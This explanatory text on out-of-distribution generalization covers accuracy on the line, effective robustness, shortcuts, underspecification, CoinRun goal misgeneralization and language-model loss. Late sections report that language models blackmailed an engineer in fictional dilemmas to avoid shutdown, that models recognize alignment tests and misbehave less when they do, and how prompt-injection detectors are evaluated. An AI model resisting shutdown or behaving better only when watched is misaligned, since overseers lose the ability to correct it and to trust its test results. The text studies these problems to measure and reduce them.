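Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The fit between the two accuracies was also poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, when Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. The $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as an extension of the Gaussian model predicts. A different split of the iWildCam photos also gave a less regular trend.

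Networks pretrained on other data sometimes follow a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for satellite images and for CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, but followed a different one on iWildCam. ImageNet networks never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than the line predicts, but still lost some. Miller and colleagues infer that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop, and that part occurs because the new images are harder for current methods.

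### A smaller gap without added robustness

Suppose a shift lowers every model's transformed accuracy by 0.5, so that $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$.

| ID accuracy | ID probit | OOD probit | OOD accuracy | Across-distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51.0% | 19.0 points |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63.4% | 16.6 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87.4% | 7.6 points |
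| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

Raising ID accuracy from 70% to 95% shrinks the gap from about 19 points to 8. Both models are on the same line, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the more accurate model learned something more robust. Any ordinary way of reaching 95% would have narrowed the gap just as much. The gap also shrinks at the bottom of the scale, where a model with 20% ID accuracy would have 9% OOD accuracy, a gap of 11 points.

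Taori and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two kinds of improvement. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that a baseline line predicts from its ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\big).$$

In the example, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 82% OOD accuracy has a gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap for the 95% model in the table. But its effective robustness is 3.7 points, while the 95% model's is zero. By this standard, many methods meant to improve robustness achieve little. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training, data augmentation and other methods did no better than ordinary training on several shifts, including ImageNetV2 and the satellite images.

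Effective robustness depends on which models define the baseline. On iWildCam, a pretrained network's effective robustness may be large when measured from the line for networks trained from scratch, but near zero when measured from the line for other pretrained networks.

Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses also raises its effective robustness, because it puts the model above the line. On the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.2, with slope 0.768 and offset −0.287, a network with 95% ID accuracy has 83.6% OOD accuracy. If it guesses on half the images, its ID accuracy falls to 52.5% and its OOD accuracy to 46.8%. The line predicts only 40.6% OOD accuracy for a network with 52.5% ID accuracy, so guessing adds 6.2 points of effective robustness even though it makes the network much less accurate on both distributions. Miller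 and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies.

### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labelled OOD data, but Baek and colleagues found that it can be estimated for neural networks without OOD labels. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. When accuracy followed a line on the probit scale, OOD agreement between pairs of networks was also a linear function of their ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and offset. Agreement did not follow a line when accuracy did not.

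One way to estimate a network's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is to measure how often pairs of networks agree on unlabelled inputs from each distribution, fit a line relating the two agreement rates, and apply that line to the network's in-distribution (ID) accuracy. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, close to the 87.9% given by a line fitted with labels. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line gives 87.6% and the line fitted with labels gives 83.6%.

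A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2, and at most about 2 on the other datasets with a clear line. The error was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which had no clear line. Users can see whether there is a line from the agreement plot, which gives them some warning before they rely on the estimate.

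It is unclear why the two lines match. Two networks can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, so agreement may not track accuracy. The slopes and offsets did not match for random forests, nearest neighbours and other methods that are not neural networks.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested the agreement method and nine other predictors on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance. The agreement method's correlation was 0.99 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and nearly 1 on ImageNetV2, but −0.64 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank worse models higher.

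Predictors did worst on three datasets in which the new data come from a group for which a shortcut gives the wrong label. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task as intended. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test group is blond men. The test group in Waterbirds is waterbirds shown against land, and in CheXpert it is chest X-rays of ill women. The agreement method scored 0.16 on CelebA, 0.47 on Waterbirds and −0.53 on CheXpert. None of the ten predictors exceeded 0.7 on CelebA, and only one did on each of the others. The CelebA test group has only 180 images, so the rankings are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain one predictor's score of −0.92 there.

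Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause, because networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. Networks that share this shortcut would also agree when they are wrong. As a check, Yu and colleagues tested the predictors separately on each class of PACS, a collection of pictures in four artistic styles. The PACS classes have no shortcut this strong, and the agreement method scored between 0.68 and 0.92 on them.

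### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Many researchers have read accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. They argue that if such shortcuts were common, models that exploit them should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. The artificial dataset Spurious-Fourier shows this pattern because the low frequency is more predictive in the training groups but misleading in the third group.

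Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy in real data. They took ten networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 benchmark had pretrained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for 1 to 10 epochs with ten new seeds. For nearly every pretrained network, higher ID accuracy across the epochs went with lower OOD accuracy, although ID accuracy varied little. A second training method, which pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features, produced a wider range of models. Among these, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then clearly fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

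An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced its result for Camelyon17 from their own models by keeping only those trained for ten epochs and plotting all the pretrained networks together. The differences between networks hid the trend within each one. They conclude that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because they tested too narrow a range of models.

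The second training method deliberately produces unusual models, so its results show what can happen more than what usually happens in practice. But with ordinary methods, Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, for example, the epochs with the highest ID accuracy differed from those with the highest OOD accuracy, so stopping at the best ID validation score gave a model with less than the best OOD accuracy.

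Sanyal and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that noisy training labels, combined with many nuisance features, can also produce a negative correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the true class. Using them may do little harm on the training distribution but more when a shift changes them.

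### Benchmarks that never reverse the shortcut

ID and OOD accuracy can also correlate positively because the shortcut still works in the shifted test set. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that takes any animal on grass for a cow. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 90% of the time in the training photographs and 80% in new ones. A model that relies on the background falls from 90% to 80%, and one that relies on shape stays at 75%. Despite this drop, the background model is more accurate on both sets, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. The correlation turns negative only if the background is right less than 75% of the time in the new photographs.

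Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets don't meet the conditions. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies one suitable kind of shift, in which features that do not cause the label reverse their relation to it or become much noisier. The 2025 paper suggests looking for such shifts in natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

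One could argue that a shortcut may rarely do harm in practice if the correlation behind it rarely reverses in naturally collected test sets. On this view, a correlation that holds in the new data as a whole is not spurious.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

A model can be more accurate than another on the new data overall but less accurate on part of it. Suppose model B has higher in-distribution accuracy than model A. On 70% of the new examples, A scores 70% and B scores 85%. On the other 30%, A scores 50% and B scores 40%. Overall, B scores 71.5% and A scores 64%, but a hospital whose patients all resemble the second group would be better off with A.

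*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. The researchers trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the correlation between transformed ID and OOD accuracy is lowest. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum near the chosen size.

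For each test set, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

| Test set | Share of OOD examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
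| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray subset is the only one that contains more than half of the OOD examples. A slightly smaller subset, with 70% of the X-rays, had a much stronger correlation of −0.83. The evidence is weak for PACS and hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples, which is more guarded than the preprint's "is often an artifact".

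OODSelect picks examples because they give a negative correlation, so with enough examples to choose from, it could simply collect those that weaker models happened to get right. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues choose the subset with some of the models and measure the correlation on others. A pattern due to luck should not carry over to the new models. The correlation on the X-rays also stayed negative, though weaker, when the two groups of models came from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation, and picking the examples that models most often misclassified did not reproduce the strong negative correlations.

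These checks hold out models but not examples, so they show that the pattern is stable across models for the chosen images, but not that it would appear in new images of the same kind. Testing that would require a way to identify images of that kind, and the descriptions so far are rough. In Terra Incognita, the chosen images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of images overall. Descriptions that language models generated for other datasets were inconsistent.

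Wrong test labels could also produce an inverse correlation. In a two-class task, models that are right 70% and 95% of the time would score 30% and 5% on mislabelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that label noise is not the cause, because the most misclassified examples mostly have a correlation near zero. This argument is not conclusive, since an example that every model gets wrong cannot produce a correlation in either direction. A more helpful result is that vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks showed positive correlations on the subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, the better vision-language models should have done worse on the subsets too.

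A subset's size can also overstate the harm. An image that every model classifies correctly does not change the models' ranking, so OODSelect can add many such images to a subset without losing the inverse pattern. Better models may therefore do worse on only a small fraction of the 55,000 chest X-rays in the largest subset.

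## When held-out data cannot expose the wrong rule

Finding X-rays on which better models do worse required labelled images from outside the training distribution. Held-out data from the training distribution can reveal that a model learned the wrong rule only if they contain enough inputs on which that rule and the intended one give different answers. Many people have only such data, and they often conclude from a low training error and a small gap that the model learned the intended rule. That conclusion assumes the data contain enough of these inputs to expose any other rule the model might have learned.

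### What a low test error rules out

Let $g$ be the intended rule, and suppose that every label follows it. The risk of a classifier $f$ is then the probability that $f$ and $g$ disagree on an input drawn from $P$. Inputs that never occur under $P$ don't affect this number, and rare ones hardly affect it. If a group of inputs makes up a share $q$ of the distribution, the error of $f$ within that group is at most

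$$\frac{R_P(f)}{q}.$$

A model with 1% error overall can be wrong about at most 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of the data. If the group makes up only a hundredth of the data, the model could be wrong about every member.

Suppose a collection of photographs shows cows on grass and camels on sand, except for one photograph in 1,000 with the backgrounds swapped. A classifier that uses only the background has an error of 0.1% on both the training and the test photographs, but it would get every cow wrong on a farm in the desert. A test set of 10,000 contains about ten swapped photographs, which anyone might take for labelling mistakes.

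Training can favour the background even when shape alone gives the right answer. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) divided handwritten digits into two classes and converted them into features that let a linear classifier separate the classes perfectly. They then added one number to represent the background. This number agreed with the label in most training examples but always indicated the wrong class at test time. The more strongly it correlated with the label in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy on the test digits. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the problem to imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data. An ordinary held-out sample would have the same correlation, so using the background would do little harm there.

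### Copies, shared sources and shared shortcuts

Near-copies of training items in a test set can make memorization look like generalization. Suppose a model has memorized its training images and is wrong about 20% of images that have no near-copy in the training set. If 40% of the test images do have a near-copy there and the model gets all of those right, its test error is $0.6 \times 20\% = 12\%$. The gap shrinks by eight points although the model is no better. Removing near-copies before splitting the data corrects the estimate.

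Several records from one source cause a similar problem even if no two of them look alike. Suppose a dataset has ten scans from each of 100 patients, half of them ill and half healthy. If 900 random scans go to training and 100 to testing, the chance that a given test scan comes from a patient with no training scans is less than one in a billion. A model that identifies patients by their anatomy and outputs each one's memorized diagnosis would make no errors on this test set, but would do no better than guessing on new patients. Keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split would reveal this failure.

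Splitting the data by patient doesn't expose a shortcut that works for all patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and photographs of other patients from the same clinics would have such marks too. The doctors may also have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the classifier with the lowest possible test error would use the ink, and choosing among models by test error would favour the shortcut. In practice, doctors would use the network to help make the diagnosis, so they might not have drawn the marks yet.

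### Leaving out whole datasets

When data come from several sources with different shortcuts, holding out an entire source can expose a model that relies on those shortcuts. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Some of these prompts ask a language model for harmful content or try to bypass its safety rules. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document for an AI agent to read.

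Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each prompt. He scored it by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

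A classifier trained to separate malicious prompts from benign ones had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation. This method shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes prompts to both the training and test sets. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which tests on each dataset after training on all the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Given one benign and one malicious prompt, the classifier rated the benign one as more likely to be malicious in 0.4% of pairs in the first evaluation and 8.8% in the second.

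The drop varied widely across the six datasets that have an official test set. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Dataset also in training | Dataset left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
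| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

For many of the datasets, a classifier can predict the label just by identifying the dataset. After Fomin merged two closely related ones, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only benign prompts. A second classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a drop, averaging 12.5 points over five of them.

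It is less clear how much of the drop is due to shortcuts. In a related classifier built on more interpretable features, Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts. The AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only training examples of one kind of attack. The overall AUC of 0.912 compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

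The drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points for the four language models with a full comparison, and none of seven standard remedies eliminated it. Even leave-one-dataset-out evaluation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the dataset left out. Fomin warns that the method understates the problem when the datasets were collected in similar ways.

### Equal test scores, different rules

Training the same network twice can produce two different rules that perform alike on held-out data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final layer's random starting weights and the order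 of the training examples.

On 9,815 held-out pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to make simple heuristics fail. One such heuristic is to answer "follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the judge thanked the guard" doesn't imply that the guard thanked the judge. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so a copy that scored 0% was consistently applying the wrong rule.

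The better and worse copies seem to be distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so the simple paths between the weights of a better copy and a worse one pass through a region of higher loss.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A model that follows the intended rule can then score as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure selects it. This differs from the surgical ink case, where the intended rule scores worse on the test set than the shortcut.

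To look for underspecification, researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on other images, 30 times. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
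|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Training runs with almost identical ImageNet accuracy differed by several points on pixelated images, and their ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do better. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because that trend appears across models whose in-distribution accuracies differ by many points. The accuracies of these runs are practically equal, so their differences on pixelated images are just scatter around the line.

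D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected because only 287 images came from that camera, but the difference was still significant in a test that accounted for sample size ($p = 0.007$). Versions of BERT with similar test scores on a language task also differed greatly in how strongly they associated professions with men or women.

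Reporting one trained network's result on shifted data can mislead, since a network trained with another seed might have done much better or worse. Training several networks with different seeds and testing each on the behaviour in question shows how much the results vary.

### CoinRun and the number of levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers often trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so they could not measure a generalization gap. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to separate training levels from test levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers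 can train on a fixed number of them and test on new ones from the same distribution.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two networks, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Smaller network: training / unseen | Gap | Larger network: training / unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
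| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

After training on 100 levels, both CoinRun networks had largely learned those particular levels. With 16,000, the gap almost disappeared. Agents in a maze game needed more levels. They still had a gap of nearly 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and closing it took about 128,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in some other games the gap is small only because agents do badly on both training and unseen levels. In CoinRun, by contrast, the larger network solved 98% of new levels.

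### The moved coin

Even a high score on unseen levels can't show that the agent has learned to get the coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that follows the rule "run to the right" gets the same reward on every training and unseen level as one that follows "get the coin". Adding more levels of this kind can't show which rule the agent has learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the coin from the end of the level by moving it to a random reachable place. The trained agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. If the agent's skills had failed instead, it would have died or got stuck.

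Each level also ends in a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change these values. One training run therefore produced two different wrong rules in two parts of the same agent.

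Measuring how often the agent got the coin would have made the failure harder to see. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the successes probably happened because the coin lay in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent.

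When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Sometimes the training data don't determine which rule is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things.

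### Training on cases like the test

A test can stop exposing a wrong rule when developers train a model on similar cases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, language models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of preventing this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

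Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the tests, each with a response in which an AI resisted temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model did misbehave less on the tests, but its low rate there was no longer a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

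Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These cases are much less like the tests, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on the advice data produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the audits.

The training data's difference from the test can't be the whole explanation, because the quality of the responses mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate rose to 19%. They also point out that the audits cover a finite set of failures. Good results are stronger evidence when the tests differ from the training data, but a model that learned a wrong rule could still pass both kinds of test.

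A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a note from the evaluation organization METR, examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

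*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic document in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Misbehaviour rose moderately, while suppressing random signals had much less effect. This suggests that recognizing tests had improved the model's results, although suppressing the signal could have changed other things too.

### Whether OOD test sets reveal shortcuts

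Many researchers test on a dataset from another source and assume that a model relying on shortcuts will do badly there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a given text. All the models they compared were trained on the SQuAD dataset.

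They measured reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that is near words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided the held-out SQuAD questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare this ranking with the one from each OOD dataset.

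Model rankings on three of the five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets were close to the ranking by shortcut reliance, with correlations of at least 0.75. The other two, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, had correlations of 0.25 and 0.09. Ordinary held-out SQuAD questions had a correlation of 0.70, though part of this may come from measuring shortcut reliance on the same questions. Even on a dataset with a high correlation, the top-scoring model may not be the one that relies least on shortcuts. The model that scored best on NewsQA, one of the three datasets with high correlations, relied on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model did.

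One reason is that OOD datasets can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each OOD dataset and measured how much it relied on the SQuAD shortcuts. For models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA, accuracy fell by about 15% and 16% when the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA was also one of the best datasets for ranking models, so shared shortcuts can't be the only reason. The two worst datasets for ranking models have unusual text formats, and Štefánik and colleagues suspect that scores on them partly depend on how well models handle the format.

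Averages over a whole out-of-distribution dataset can also hide groups of examples where a shortcut fails, as OODSelect found in images and text. Test sets like HANS avoid this by including only cases where a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer, but someone has to suspect the shortcut before building such a test set.

### Warning signs inside the network

Measurements of a network's internal activations might warn of failure before anyone knows what the new data will look like. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, examined the layer just before a network's output, where the images of each class form a cloud of points. They measured each cloud's effective dimension $D$, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, its radius $R$, and its utility $\Psi$, which approaches zero if training squeezes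 the cloud to a point. For $P$ classes, the number of dimensions needed to separate the clouds is

$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

Chou and colleagues tested networks on new classes by freezing every layer except the last and training a new last layer. Among networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, those with lower $D$ and $\Psi$ did worse on the new classes, even though a lower $D$ makes the training classes easier to separate. The researchers suggest that the worse networks had specialized too narrowly in features useful for the original ten classes.

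They then looked at 20 architectures for which a public library offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For the architectures where the two geometric measures agreed, they used the measures to predict which set would do better on each of nine other datasets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

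The 126 comparisons come from only 14 architectures, eight of them from one family, RegNet. The predictions were right in 58 of 72 comparisons for RegNets and 34 of 54 for the rest. For three vision transformers, they were right in only 12 of 27, fewer than expected from guessing.

Geometry was also less useful when the classes stayed the same. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor on corrupted versions of the original images. Success on new classes also doesn't show which rule the original classifier uses. A network may compute features for both an animal's shape and its background, yet base its original output on the background alone. A new last layer could then use the shape features and do well, while the original one would still classify a cow in the desert as a camel.

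## Training loss and held-out loss in language models

Developers usually train large language models on each piece of text only once. The loss they record during training therefore already measures performance on new text, so comparing it with held-out loss shows almost nothing about overfitting.

### Next-token loss in a single pass

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is cross-entropy, with the token that follows as the correct label, so assigning that token a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives a loss of 4.61. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, lowers the average loss over a huge mixture of web pages, books and code. Researchers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a perplexity of about 31, which is the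 same uncertainty as an even choice among 31 tokens.

Let $f_{t-1}$ be the model after $t-1$ updates and $B_t$ the next batch. The software computes the loss on $B_t$, logs it, and only then changes the weights. If the batches are independent draws from the training mixture $P$, then $f_{t-1}$ depends only on earlier batches, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{B_t}(f_{t-1}) \mid f_{t-1}\big] = R_P(f_{t-1}).$$

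The logged loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of risk, for the same reason that test error is. A held-out sample from the same data mixture has the same expected loss under the same weights, so the gap between logged and held-out loss averages zero however much the model has memorized.

A logged gap clearly different from zero usually comes from the data or from how the software averages the loss. The held-out text may come from a different mix of sources than the training text. Later batches may repeat passages from earlier ones, which lowers the logged loss. If developers switch to cleaner text late in training, the logged loss can fall just because the new text is easier to predict.

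Measuring the finished model's within-distribution gap requires rescoring the model on its old batches. By the replace-one identity, this gap reflects memorization averaged over the training text. It can be far from the logged gap even after a single pass through the training data, as in Ranade and Sahai's linear model.

Even after rescoring, the average loss can hide memorization. If a model has memorized one passage in 10,000, so that its loss there is 0.1 instead of 2.5, the average falls by only 0.00024. To find that passage, one needs the loss on each passage separately, ideally compared with the loss of a model that never trained on it.

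### Comparing reused data with fresh data

If the gap is near zero by construction in one-pass training, and equals the test error in a network that fits every label, it explains little in either case. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed another comparison. They train one network on a limited dataset, reusing it for many epochs, and an identical one for the same number of updates on fresh examples only. Writing $f_t$ for the first network after $t$ updates and $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$ for the second, they split the test error as

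$$\hat R_T(f_t) = \hat R_T(f_t^{\text{fresh}}) + \big[\hat R_T(f_t) - \hat R_T(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\big].$$

The first term measures how well the network learns with unlimited fresh data. The bracketed term, called the bootstrap error, is the test error added by reusing data. Neither term includes training error. Suppose a network has 1% training error and 12% test error, while an identical network trained only on fresh data has 10% test error. The generalization gap is then 11 points, but reusing data added only 2 points to the test error.

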